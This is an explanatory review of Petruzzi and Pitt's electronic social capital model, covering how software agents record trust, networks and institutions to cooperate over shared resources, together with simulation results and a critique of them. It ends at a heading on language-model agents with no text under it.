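# Jeremy Pitt and collaborators on social capital, trust and cooperation in multi-agent systems

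## What problem is social capital meant to solve among software agents?

Social capital is a social science term for what people gain from good reputations, personal ties and shared rules when they have to act together. Since 2013, a group around Jeremy Pitt at Imperial College London has turned the idea into data and rules that computer programs can use. These programs have different owners and no central controller, but must share a resource, such as a limited supply of electricity, without ruining it for everyone.

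Pitt is Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems and, according to Imperial College London's *Lab Members* page, develops formal models of social processes for use in engineering. Patricio Petruzzi did much of the development work for his doctoral thesis, *Electronic Social Capital for Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems* (2016). Pitt supervised it with Dídac Busquets, who helped turn the sociologists' concepts into computational ones. The thesis had funding from the Autonomic Power System, a British research council project on future electricity networks, which partly explains why household appliances appear so often in the work. Andrzej Nowak, a social psychologist, wrote a 2014 essay with Pitt that Technology and Society later published online as *The Reinvention of Social Capital for Socio-Technical Systems* (2017).

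The group's method is called sociologically-inspired computing. Given an engineering problem, the researchers look for a theory of how people solve similar problems, formalize it, program it, and test experimentally whether the program solves the original problem. Here the problem is cooperation, and the theory comes mostly from the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

### Shared resources and free riders

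In this literature, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact. Petruzzi deals with open systems, which agents can join or leave at any time. No agent in these systems knows the others' goals or the whole environment. Because the agents have different owners, each is likely to pursue its own interests, and some will be unreliable.

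The agents also negotiate repeatedly, and each round has to finish before the next begins. The computing itself may use up the resource they are trying to share, as when battery-powered sensors use energy to work out how to divide energy. A quick, decent decision can therefore be better than a perfect one that arrives late or uses too much of the resource.

Such agents face collective action problems, in which all gain if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the work to the others. An agent that benefits from a shared effort without contributing is a free rider. A system can tolerate a few free riders, but they threaten its stability and take advantage of the agents that follow the rules.

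The classic pessimistic account is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which he imagined herdsmen sharing an open pasture. To illustrate his argument with made-up numbers, suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2, spread evenly over all ten. The owner loses only 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead, so adding an animal is the sensible choice for each herdsman. But if all ten do it, each gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

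Three years earlier, the economist Mancur Olson had made a related point about groups in general. People with a common interest often don't act on it together, because each has a reason to let the others do the work. Olson proposed giving the benefits only to those who take part. That works for a members' club but is much harder with a river or a power line that serves the whole street.

A standard engineering response would be to treat the situation as a strategic game and have each agent compute an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Petruzzi raises several objections to this. One is that game theory usually ignores the option of refusing to play, but a modeller can add refusal as another move. A stronger objection is that, when he wrote, researchers had no efficient general method for finding equilibria in games with many players,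 and an open system may have hundreds of players.

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used game theory to show in 1981 that when two players meet repeatedly and neither knows which meeting will be the last, strategies other than always refusing to cooperate can be stable. They stressed how useful it is for players to tell partners apart and treat them differently. To do this, an agent needs some record of who has behaved well, and social capital, as Petruzzi formulated it, is largely such a record.

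Ostrom disagreed with Hardin on empirical grounds. She studied communities that shared fisheries, forests, grazing land and irrigation water, and found that some had exhausted the resource while others had kept it going for generations under rules they made themselves. She objected that the pessimistic models hold people's circumstances fixed for the sake of analysis, and that policymakers then assume real people cannot change them. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), added laboratory evidence that simply letting participants talk to one another reduced overharvesting and raised joint payoffs, contrary to the game-theoretic prediction. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also gave her grounds to doubt that governments always manage resources better than users do.

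This is consistent with Hardin's arithmetic, because the arithmetic applies to people who cannot make binding rules, and Ostrom's successful communities had made some. She called such a set of rules an institution. Its members agree to follow the rules, can change them, and face sanctions for breaking them. She drew eight design principles from her cases, and Petruzzi describes them as necessary and sufficient for a self-governing institution to last. That is a strong claim for a list based on case studies. Four of the eight matter for the simulations.

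One design principle is that the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it, partly because they usually know the local conditions best. Another is monitoring both the resource and members' behavior. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table in the journal Ecology and Society, describes the monitors as either the users themselves or at least partly accountable to them. The resources for monitoring usually come from members' contributions.

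Graduated sanctions are penalties that depend on how serious the offence is and how often the member has offended. A light first penalty lets a member who broke a rule by accident return to good standing, which is useful among programs because they may break rules through a fault rather than bad intent. The last of the four is that large resources need nested institutions, in which small groups run their own affairs inside bigger ones, as villages might within a river basin.

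By 2012, Pitt and colleagues had put these principles into computational form as systems called self-organising electronic institutions, which gave agents rules, votes and penalties. These institutions did not specify how an agent should choose its actions, or which rules it should vote for, when the outcome depends so heavily on what the other agents do. Petruzzi's thesis uses social capital to address this problem.

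### Ostrom and Ahn's model

Social scientists disagree about what social capital is. James Coleman (1988) located it in changes in the relations among people that make action easier. Robert Putnam used the term for features of social organisation such as networks, norms and trust. Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant used it for the resources that come with belonging to a lasting network of acquaintances. The economist Robert Solow criticised the whole field for "vague ideas" and "casual empiricism". Ostrom and Ahn (2008), in *The Meaning of Social Capital and its Link to Collective Action*, accepted that such criticisms were often valid, but argued that social capital could be carefully defined and deserved a place beside physical and human capital.

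The Imperial group adopted the definition of social capital that Ostrom and the political scientist T. K. Ahn had given in 2003: "an attribute of individuals that enhances their ability to solve collective action problems". This suits programmers because an attribute of an individual can be stored in one agent's memory, whereas a system without a centre has no obvious place to store a feature of social organisation. The definition also refers directly to collective action problems, which the group wanted to solve. Putnam counts trust as part of social capital, while Ostrom and Ahn treat it as something social capital produces, so a modeller using their definition can separate cause from effect.

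In Ostrom and Ahn's model, as Petruzzi sets it out, social capital takes three forms. Trustworthiness is a reputation, a shared understanding of how willing someone is to honour commitments, whereas trust is another party's decision to rely on them. Networks are the strong and weak ties through which people communicate. Institutions are the rules that people agree to live by. All three contribute to trust, which Ostrom and Ahn called "glue", and trust leads to collective action, though the circumstances of the case also play a part.

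Petruzzi is interested in reliance trust, a shortcut based on past experience, rather than the risk trust that someone extends at a first encounter. He borrows the philosopher Andrew Jones's analysis of the decision to trust. For example, a farmer who leaves a sluice gate unguarded overnight believes that there is a rule about whose turn it is, expects the neighbours to follow it, and expects somebody to punish them if they do not. With these beliefs in place, the farmer need not work out what each neighbour stands to gain from opening the gate. This could save a lot of reasoning for an agent with little time and many partners.

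Ostrom's irrigation example shows how social capital might carry over from one problem to another. An irrigation system contains two shared resources, the channel and the water. The channel needs upkeep, and every farmer would rather let the others dig out the silt. The farmers also have to divide the water, and those at the top of the channel can take all of it before any reaches the bottom. Taken alone, the water problem seems hopeless for those at the bottom.

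But the same people meet in both settings. Farmers who maintain the channel together year after year acquire reputations, get to know one another and become used to keeping common rules, and this carries over when they share the water. One of the hypotheses in Petruzzi's thesis, drawn from this example, is that social capital from one electronic institution can help another succeed when the two depend on each other.

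Bargaining power could also explain the example. If the farmers at the top cannot maintain the channel alone, those at the bottom can refuse to dig until they get their water. This would work even if the farmers had no regard for each other. Both forces are probably present in a real village, but in a simulation the experimenter can switch one of them off.

### Favours between smart meters

The group's first attempt to program social capital, in the two-page workshop paper *Self Organising Flexible Demand for Smart Grid* (Petruzzi, Busquets and Pitt, 2013), was much simpler than this model and used only favours. Households in a neighbourhood with a limited electricity supply want to run washing machines and dishwashers at hours that suit them. A smart meter normally reports to the utility company. Pitt and Nowak explain in their Technology and Society essay that here the meter would act for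 the household, swapping time slots with other meters.

Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), a later team that rebuilt the design, describe it most fully in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*. Each of 96 agents represents one household and requests four one-hour slots a day, at one kilowatt-hour each. No more than 16 agents may use the same hour. Total demand is 384 slots a day (96 × 4), which equals total capacity (24 × 16), so there is enough electricity for everyone, though often not at the hour they want.

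The day then goes like this:

1. The system hands out slots at random, without asking for anyone's preferences. On average that meets about one request in six.
2. Each agent puts the slots it does not want on a shared board, anonymously.
3. Over a number of rounds, agents ask to swap one of their slots for one on the board.
4. The agent that receives a request accepts or refuses, according to its type.

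A selfish agent accepts a swap only if it gains an hour it asked for. A social agent also accepts swaps that don't benefit it, provided that it loses no hour it wanted and owes the other agent a favour. Suppose household A holds the 6 p.m. hour, which it doesn't need, and household B asks for it, offering 10 a.m., which A doesn't need either. If A is selfish, it refuses. If A is social, it checks whether B has helped it before and, if so, accepts and marks the favour as repaid.

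In Petruzzi's slightly different account of the bookkeeping, each agent keeps its own count of favours done and received, and a swap that pleases both sides counts as a favour received by both. Each then owes the other something, so goodwill can build up through trades that leave neither side worse off.

In the 2013 work, a population of social agents got more of its preferred slots than a population of selfish ones. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2025), in *Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems*, reran the comparison with the same settings. They measured satisfaction as the share of its requested slots that an agent ends up with. After one day the two populations were almost the same, with averages of 0.683 for the selfish agents and 0.696 for the social ones. After 100 days the selfish agents had not improved, while the social agents had reached 0.834.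 The highest possible average was 0.852, because some hours attract more requests than there are places. The delay makes sense because the agents owe almost nothing on the first day, so the social ones behave much like selfish ones until debts build up.

In 2020, Brooks and colleagues used the model to test whether agents have any reason to keep count of favours. They programmed social agents to accept every harmless swap, whether or not they owed anything. When the whole population consisted of these agents, satisfaction reached its highest level on the first day, given enough rounds of swapping. Recording favours therefore only slows things down when every agent is this generous.

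The answer changes when selfish agents are present and agents can copy types they see doing better. Without the record of favours, selfish agents exploited the generous ones and often remained about half of the population. With the record, they could no longer get harmless swaps without giving favours in return, and copying all but eliminated them. The record is useful mainly as protection against free riders, since average satisfaction across the whole population differed much less and in short runs was higher without it.

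How well that protection works depends on the neighbourhood. When requests were spread evenly over the day, the social type took over in all 100 of the 2025 runs. Brooks and colleagues then used appliance data from real British households, and the social type won only 56 runs out of 100, because households tend to want the same hours and so have fewer chances to do each other favours. Agents could also collect favours as social agents, then turn selfish and keep using the credit.

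The number of households mattered even more. The social type won 84 runs with 24 households but only one with 192, since two agents in a large group seldom meet often enough to return a favour. But the 24 households finished with a satisfaction of only 0.623 after the social type had taken over, about the same as the 192 achieved under selfishness, because a small group has fewer slots to trade. Mixing pensioners with younger people who live alone helped the social type, which won 90 runs out of 100 at the original size of 96 households.

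In this system, a favour counts only between the two agents involved. Nobody owes a newcomer anything, and an agent that has treated fifty neighbours well is still a stranger to the next one. The system also has no rules for members to agree on or enforce. Petruzzi made much the same criticism of the early examples in general, including his own. He argued that they left social capital implicit, had little connection with one another, and informed individuals' decisions more than a community's.

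## How does an agent record social capital and use it to decide?

Electronic social capital, the model at the centre of Petruzzi's thesis, replaces the single count of favours with three stores of numbers, one for each of Ostrom and Ahn's forms of social capital: trustworthiness, networks and institutions. Every number lies between 0 and 1. Each agent keeps its own stores and updates them from its own observations, so two agents can rate the same neighbour differently. Record-keeping and decision-making are separate parts of the program, so a designer can add another form of social capital, or change how the agent decides, without rewriting the rest.

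### From event to record

Suppose household B has agreed with its neighbours to keep its washing machine off at 6 p.m., runs it anyway, and is fined by their institution. Household A's agent learns of the fine and translates it into an event, "agent sanctioned". The event has a weight above 0 and no higher than 1, and a note of which stores of social capital it affects. Other events include messages, votes, rewards, expulsions, agents joining or leaving an institution and, where the agents share a resource, demands and allocations.

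The fine lowers B's value in the networks store, because B broke a rule, and raises the institution's value in the institutions store, because it enforced the rule. The increase fits Jones's analysis, in which trust depends partly on expecting somebody to punish cheats. But frequent fines also mean frequent offences, so an institution with many cheats could get a high value by fining them often.

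The networks store is a graph, with a point for each agent and a value on the line between any two. It includes ties between third parties, so if A watches B cheat C, A lowers the value on the line between B and C. The institutions store holds one value per institution, starting at 0.5.

The trustworthiness store holds a separate score for each agent from each source of reputation. One source is agent A's own experience, measured as the share of games they played together in which the other agent cooperated. If B cooperated in 33 of their 99 encounters, defected in 33 and refused to play in 33, A ignores the refusals and gives B a score of 0.5. A second source combines agents' reports about others they have dealt with, and a third combines institutions' reports about whether members followed the rules. In the thesis, a "global entity" combines the agents' reports, which fits a little awkwardly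 with a system meant to have no centre. Each new score replaces the old one because it already takes past behaviour into account.

Petruzzi warns that the two pooled scores do not show how cooperative an agent is. An institution that doesn't require cooperation gives good marks to members who never cooperate. Agents' reports have a similar flaw, which is easiest to see in a restaurant game he uses in some simulations. Diners split the bill equally, and a diner reports a success if its share is no more than the price of its order. When everyone orders the expensive dish, everyone pays full price and reports a success, though all would have been better off with the cheap one.

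The reports can also hurt cooperators. Say three diners order a dish costing 1 and a fourth orders one costing 2. Each pays 1.25, so the three thrifty diners report a failure, and their reports cover everyone at the table, including one another. The score for following rules is closer to what Ostrom and Ahn meant by trustworthiness, a willingness to honour commitments, but it is only as informative as the rules.

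### The update rule

The networks and institutions stores use the same arithmetic. Call the current value s and the weight of the event w:

- After an event that helps cooperation, the new value is s + w(1 − s).
- After an event that harms it, the new value is s(1 − w).

The first formula moves the value a fraction w of the way towards 1, and the second moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0, so the value stays between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, one cooperative act gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. A second gives 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.595. A defection then gives 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.5355. If the defection had come first, the final value would have been 0.5545, because recent events count for more.

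When all events have the same weight, the two formulas are really one. Write x = 1 for a cooperative act and x = 0 for a defection, and both become

new value = (1 − w)s + wx.

This is a moving average in which the influence of each past act fades by a factor of 1 − w with every new one. If the other agent cooperates at random with probability p, the expected new value is (1 − w)s + wp, so the gap between s and p shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − w each time, and the value settles around p. With w = 0.1, about 22 events remove nine tenths of the initial gap. The value still fluctuates after that, typically by about 0.11 either way for an agent that cooperates half the time. A smaller w reduces the fluctuation but makes the estimate slower to adjust.

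The weight can be very small, as in Petruzzi's example of a sanction with w = 0.00005 applied to an institution that starts at 0.5. The thesis gives the result as 0.50025, but the rule gives 0.5 + 0.00005 × 0.5 = 0.500025, so the printed increase is ten times too large. An institution would need about 4,500 of these sanctions to climb from 0.5 to 0.6, so such a small weight makes sense only in a very long simulation.

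### From record to decision

When A has to decide whether to cooperate with B, it takes a weighted average of the relevant numbers, which Petruzzi calls indicators. These weights are separate from the weights on events. In the basic version all indicators count equally, and A cooperates if the average is at least 0.5. Suppose B has a reputation of 0.5, a tie with A of 0.595 and membership of an institution that A values at 0.7. The average is 0.598, so A cooperates. One further defection would lower the tie to 0.5355 and the average to 0.579, and A would still cooperate.

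Because the average includes the institution's value, a stranger from a respected institution starts with some credit, which newcomers did not get under the favours system. An average of exactly 0.5 counts as a yes, so agents can cooperate before they have any evidence. However, one high value can offset two low ones. An agent with a reputation of 0.35 and a tie of 0.35 still passes if its institution's value is 0.9.

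A long good record can also hide a change of behaviour. Suppose B cooperates with A a hundred times and then starts to cheat every time. After ten defections the tie, with w = 0.1, has fallen to 0.35, but A's own reputation score for B is still 100/110, or 0.91. The score stays high because it weights old and new games equally. If A averaged only these two numbers, it would stop cooperating only after the eighteenth defection.

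An agent makes decisions about an institution using the single value it stores for that institution. It may leave an institution whose value drops below a threshold, and it judges an invitation by both the institution and the agent that sent it. In some simulations, agents also occasionally join institutions at random, with a higher chance of joining those they value more, which lets them learn about institutions they would otherwise never try.

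Petruzzi's early results suggested that the indicators are not equally useful everywhere, since agents using fewer forms of social capital sometimes did as well as agents using all three. In a later version he replaced the plain average, which treats every indicator the same everywhere, with a support vector machine. This is a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between yes and no. The boundary can be curved, so a low reputation might matter a lot in one range and hardly at all in another.

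A new agent has no examples to learn from, so Petruzzi supplies artificial ones. He lists possible combinations of indicator values, to two decimal places, and labels each by the old rule, which is yes if the average is at least 0.5. The agent therefore starts out deciding much as it would under that rule. It then saves about half of its decisions and waits for feedback. When feedback arrives, the agent adds the decision to the examples, reversing the label if the decision turned out badly. Once 1% of the examples have changed, the program retrains.

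Reversing the label assumes that the opposite choice would have been right, which may be false. Refusals are even harder to learn from, because an agent that never joined an institution has little evidence of what joining would have brought. Learning may also be slow. If the artificial examples cover every combination of three indicators, there are just over a million of them (101³), and about 10,000 must change before the first retraining.

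### Does social capital make decisions simpler?

Pitt, Busquets and Petruzzi (2014), in *Social Capital as a Complexity Reduction Mechanism for Decision Making*, argued that when working out the best agreement takes more effort than the agreement is worth, agents do better to rely on their memory of past dealings. In his thesis, Petruzzi argued more formally that the time a decision takes grows linearly with the number of indicators and doesn't depend on the number of players or strategies. He contrasted this with computing the game's Nash equilibrium.

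Equilibria are hard to compute in general. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomize, but finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but no known method finds it in a manageable time as the problem grows. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved this hardness result for four-player games, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two-player games.

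*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) shows that, for two players, allowing an approximate answer leaves the problem just as hard if the permitted error has to shrink as the number of possible moves grows. All of this assumes that PPAD problems have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproved. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve any problem whose answers they can quickly check, would overturn that belief. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes the question of whether P equals NP as still open.

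But the general case is a harsh comparison. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), gave fast methods for finding correlated equilibria, which differ from Nash equilibria, in many large games. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted go-between picks a combination of moves and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. They also showed that even Nash equilibria are easy to find when the players are interchangeable and far outnumber the available strategies.

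Equilibria are easy to find in Petruzzi's own test games. Ryan, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010) proved that a game with interchangeable players and two actions always has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and they gave a fast method for finding one. The diners in the restaurant game are playing such a game once they have sat down, and in equilibrium they all order the expensive dish. In the two-player games, an agent can read the equilibrium off a table with four cells. The simulated agents that play the equilibrium therefore do less computing than the ones that use social capital. Petruzzi argues that his method is hardly more complex than looking up an equilibrium worked out in advance. That may be true of the final decision, but his method also requires an agent to keep records of other agents, which the lookup does not.

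Computing an equilibrium gives a stable choice for every player, while Petruzzi's rule estimates whether a particular partner is likely to cooperate. The rule offers no guarantee against a partner that understands it. An agent that cooperates 60% of the time will have a reputation of 0.6 and a tie that hovers around 0.6, so it can defect four times in ten and others will usually still cooperate with it. It would be fairer to compare Petruzzi's rule with other rules that need little computation, such as copying the partner's last move. Copying is a special case of Petruzzi's rule in which w = 1 and the agent looks only at the tie. The tie then becomes 1 after the partner cooperates and 0 after it defects, so the agent repeats the partner's last move.

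A stronger argument for using memory is that it requires much less information. To compute an equilibrium, an agent needs to know the game. As Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out, writing down a general game takes a number for every combination of strategies, and a hundred agents with two choices each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Agents in an open system don't know one another's goals, so they couldn't fill in the numbers anyway. Petruzzi's agents only need to see what others do and recognise which acts help cooperation.

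Recording social capital takes memory and computation, and some of this grows with the population. A complete graph has 4,950 ties for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000, and each agent keeps its own graph. In the basic version, the agent decides quickly because it reads only the tie between itself and its partner. The thesis also allows one indicator for each of the partner's ties, so the number of indicators, and with it the time per decision, could grow with the population. Group decisions also take longer, because in the restaurant game the agent averages its view of everyone at the table. The support vector machine also has to be retrained, and Petruzzi set the 1% trigger mainly to limit that computation.

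Some of the difficulty has also moved from the agent to the designer, who must decide in advance how much each event matters. Petruzzi weighted events by how significant they seemed to him, so ten sanctions count about as much as one expulsion. He says the exact values matter less than the proportions between them. The proportions can matter a lot. If a defection weighs ten times as much as a cooperative act, the tie to an agent that cooperates 90% of the time settles at about 0.47, just below the threshold, instead of near 0.9. That might suit a system in which a single failure does serious harm, but it would shut out good partners where faults are common and harmless.

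In one simulation, agents found the good institutions in fewer rounds when Petruzzi gave sanctions ten or a hundred times more weight, so a poor choice of weight can slow learning considerably. The support vector machine doesn't solve this, because it only learns how to combine the indicators. The designer still sets the weights of the events that produce them.

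## Do agents with social capital do better in simulations?

Agents with social capital usually do better, but only after a slow start and against opponents whose strategies never change. Petruzzi tested his model in two-player games, a shared restaurant bill and a neighbourhood electricity supply. In each, agents he calls social players base their decisions on electronic social capital and compete with agents that follow simpler rules.

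### Games between two players

The simulations began with 160 agents, ten of each of 16 types. In every round the program paired them at random, and each agent chose to cooperate, defect or refuse to play. If either agent refused, neither gained or lost anything.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player cooperates, it loses 2 and the defector earns 3. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the other does, although two cooperators do better than two defectors. In another game, full convergence, cooperating always earns a player more. Both players earn 1 if both cooperate, lose 1 if only one does, and lose 2 if neither does.

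Seven types were social players, one for each combination of the trustworthiness, networks and institutions stores. They cooperated with partners they rated highly enough and refused the rest, so they never defected. Seven more types kept the same kinds of record but defected at random in 10% to 75% of rounds. Equilibrium players played the single-round equilibrium, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in full convergence. Random players chose by chance.

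The table gives average final scores over ten runs for ten of the types. The last column covers runs in which each pair played one of four games, picked at random every round.

| Type of player | Prisoner's dilemma | Full convergence | Four games mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, all three stores | 54,404 | 31,027 | 30,242 |
| Social, networks and institutions | 53,118 | 30,736 | 29,866 |
| Social, trustworthiness and institutions | 52,715 | 30,791 | 31,318 |
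| Social, trustworthiness and networks | 47,871 | 27,170 | 28,571 |
| Social, networks only | 47,754 | 27,109 | 28,485 |
| Social, trustworthiness only | 46,393 | 26,366 | 27,350 |
| Social, institutions only | 45,216 | 28,935 | 24,042 |
| All three stores, defects 10% of the time | 45,735 | 16,238 | 20,826 |
| Equilibrium | 31,991 | 29,758 | 9,080 |
| Random | 18,381 | −10,913 | −2,506 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium players led at first because social players cooperate with agents they know nothing about. The social players with all three stores didn't overtake them until around round 8,000, but any two of the 160 agents meet about once in 159 rounds, so by then each agent had met each of the others only about 50 times.

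Much of the advantage came from remembering partners. Social players that used only their own experience of others (the trustworthiness store) closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the equilibrium players' score and the best score. Institutions accounted for most of the rest. They may have helped by giving agents better information, but some also gave a cheat's fine to the victim, so members could earn points that other players could not.

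Agents with all three stores that defected in 10% of rounds finished 16% behind those that never did, even though each successful defection earns an extra point. Either their partners often refused to play or the fines were heavy, or both. This is some reassurance about the weakness in the decision rule, which lets an agent defect fairly often and still look acceptable. But these agents defected at random, and one that chose when to defect might do better.

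Agents with social capital did less well under full convergence. Equilibrium players, which always cooperated, beat all the social players without institutions and those that used institutions alone. A record could help little here, because cooperating is worth more than refusing as long as the partner cooperates more than half the time, and only one of the 16 types, the agents that defected in 75% of rounds, fell short of that. Social players without institutions probably refused too many partners worth playing with.

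The break-even point is also one half in the prisoner's dilemma, since cooperating with a partner that cooperates half the time earns an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 points, the same as refusing. The decision rule's threshold of 0.5 therefore suits these payoffs. If a cheated cooperator lost 4 points instead of 2, the partner would have to cooperate two thirds of the time for the agent to break even, and a designer would need to raise the threshold.

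When the agents played all four games, equilibrium players fell to 29% of the best score. Agents they had cheated in one game refused to play them in any other, including games in which the equilibrium players would have cooperated. Reputation carried over between settings, as it did among Ostrom's farmers, but here the reputation was bad. The social players also missed out on points by refusing these partners. Players with two stores instead of three scored highest in this mixture, but the gap was under 4% and the score tables include no measure of spread, so it may be chance.

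Petruzzi also looked at which institutions the agents belonged to after 25,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Most social players were in institutions that fined cheats. The occasional defectors were in some of these too, but not in those where penalties grew with each offence. Few agents of any kind stayed where nobody enforced the rules. He reads this as agents choosing rules that suit them, but it is only one run. Part of the pattern also follows from the design, because fines raise an institution's value in the agents' records. And since the heaviest graduated penalty is expulsion, the defectors may have been expelled from those institutions rather than choosing to avoid them.

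### Splitting a restaurant bill

Suppose five diners agree to split the bill equally. The cheap meal costs 1 and brings 1 unit of joy, and the expensive meal costs 2 and brings 1.5. Satisfaction is joy divided by the price paid. If all five order the cheap meal, each pays 1 and has a satisfaction of 1. If one switches to the expensive meal, the bill rises to 6 and everyone pays 1.2. The satisfaction of the one who switched rises to 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, while that of the others drops to 0.83. If all five switch, each pays 2 and has a satisfaction of 0.75.

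Agents in this simulation could choose which dinner to attend. Different institutions ran the dinners, and a social player went to the one whose institution it valued most. It then ordered the cheap meal if its average rating of the players at the table was high enough.

The population consisted of 50 social players, 50 agents that always ordered the expensive meal, and 50 that ordered at random. Over 50 runs, the big spenders did best at first because the social players helped pay for their dinners. The social players then gathered in institutions that fined big spenders and expelled repeat offenders, and from about round 42 they were the most satisfied group.

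With larger populations in the same proportions, the social players took longer to get ahead, but the delay grew more slowly than the population. Petruzzi takes this as evidence against Olson's view that large groups find it harder to act together. I don't think the simulation supports this, because Olson's argument is about incentives, and the social players don't respond to them. When everyone else orders the cheap meal, the satisfaction from switching rises from 1.25 at a table of five to 1.43 at a table of twenty. A social player ignores this and orders the cheap meal whenever its records allow.

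The result suggests that agents can still find cooperative partners in a large population. They had trouble doing this under the favours system because a favour counted only between two households. Pooled reports and institutions may explain the difference.

Agents with networks and institutions did about as well as agents that also had the trustworthiness store, although Petruzzi had expected agents with more forms of social capital to do better. Agents with only institutions did worst. The trustworthiness store probably added little because diners' reports are a poor guide to who cooperates. For the electricity simulations, Petruzzi switched to the learning version of the decision rule.

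### Sharing electricity

In every round of the electricity game, each household generates a random amount of electricity between 0 and 1 and needs another random amount in the same range. It can store any surplus, which wastes half of it, or put it in a common pool, which wastes a tenth. A household with 0.4 to spare can therefore keep 0.2 for later or give its neighbours 0.36 now. Households that run short buy from the main grid.

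The average shortfall and the average surplus are both 1/6 of a unit per round. If everyone stored, half the surplus would survive and households would buy 1/12 of a unit, or 16.7% of their average need. If everyone pooled and the pool always balanced, they would buy only 3.3%. Pooling is better for the group, but each household would do better still by taking from the pool and storing its own surplus.

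Each electricity pool in the simulation was run by an institution with its own rules for sharing out electricity, fining members that took too much and expelling those that gave nothing. Free riders joined every pool they could, contributed nothing and voted yes to every proposal, even to expel other free riders. With 30 agents of each type in one location, free riders started out ahead, but social players tried different pools, learned which ones worked and voted the free riders out. In this setup, agents with all three forms of social capital did moderately better than agents with two.

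Petruzzi then set up three locations and let their institutions join larger ones, following Ostrom's principle of nested institutions. With one layer, households could share only within their own location. With more layers, a pool could pass its surplus up to an institution that linked neighbouring locations, where one of the pool's members represented it.

By round 500, social players with one layer used 0.68 times as much grid electricity as they had at round 50. With three layers, they used 0.55 times that same round 50 amount. Free riders' use rose to 1.27 times their own round 50 amount with one layer and 1.24 times with three. The extra layers therefore reduced grid electricity use by about 19% for social players and about 2% for free riders.

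Some of that saving would probably occur without social capital, because a larger pool balances surpluses and shortages better however its members make decisions. The simulations didn't include agents that always pooled and kept no records, so the results show that social players can make good use of nested institutions, but not that they need social capital to do so.

Petruzzi shuffled the agents between locations every 150 rounds, which was the closest he came to testing whether social capital from one institution helps in another. Fifty rounds into the simulation, social players were buying 14.8% of their electricity from the grid. At the same stage after the first move the figure was 12.96%, and later it was 12.7%. They settled in faster, but they had also had time to learn which rules work well, and that knowledge would help even among strangers. Erasing some agents' records of one another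 before a move, while keeping what they had learned about rules, would separate the two explanations.

### How good were the opponents?

Petruzzi himself calls the rival strategies in the restaurant game "simplistic", and those in the other games are simplistic too. Equilibrium players treated each round as if it were the only one, although the games repeated thousands of times. Game theory doesn't justify this, since Axelrod and Hamilton showed that cooperation can be stable between players that keep meeting. The equilibrium players also had no memory and could not refuse a partner, so the social players had more information and an extra move.

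The equilibrium players were at a further disadvantage in one of the four mixed games, a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they make the same move and lose 1 if they don't. Both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria, but Petruzzi programmed the equilibrium players to defect, so they lost a point whenever a social player agreed to play. Cooperating would have been just as consistent with game theory and would have earned them a point each time. Some of their collapse to 9,080 points is therefore due to how they were programmed.

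The most obvious opponent missing from the simulations is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Including it would have shown how much the three stores add. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat soon earns 1 point a round, while a social player that refuses to play earns nothing. Tit-for-tat might do worse against occasional cheats, since it would answer each defection with another. I don't know which would win overall.

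The mix of agents also helped social players in the two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 70 of the 160 agents never defected and only 10 always did, so there were many good partners to find.

### When agents can change their strategy

Petruzzi concludes from the restaurant game that social capital gives reluctant individuals a reason to follow the group's norms. His simulations can't show this, because the big spenders and free riders never changed their behaviour, however badly they did. Social players only avoided, fined or expelled them.

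The follow-up work on the favours system comes closer to a test. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2022), in *Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption*, point out that under that system's rules an all-social population is bound to do better than an all-selfish one, because every swap helps somebody and harms nobody, and social agents accept more swaps. It is harder to establish whether a selfish agent would have any reason to change.

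To find out, Brooks and colleagues let agents copy one another in their 2020 simulations. At the end of each day, some agents compared their satisfaction with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent had done better, the first copied its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their satisfaction. An agent that got two of its four preferred hours and saw another get three had a 25% chance of switching. The 2022 version used a gentler curve, which lowered the chance to about 12% for the same difference.

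This copying nearly eliminated the selfish type only when agents kept count of favours. Even then, it took longer when every agent could switch every day, because agents would copy a selfish agent that happened to get all its preferred hours in the morning's random draw. So agents that care only about their own results can come to cooperate, provided the system stops free riders from getting the same benefits.

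I doubt that this carries over directly to electronic social capital. Under the favours system, social agents start out behaving much like selfish ones, whereas Petruzzi's social players cooperate with strangers, and defectors exploit them until enough records accumulate. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors stayed ahead on total points for about 8,000 rounds. If agents had copied whoever had the most points, many social players might have become defectors before their records became useful. Adding copying to Petruzzi's own games would settle this with a fairly small change to the program.

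### Would it work for language-model agents?

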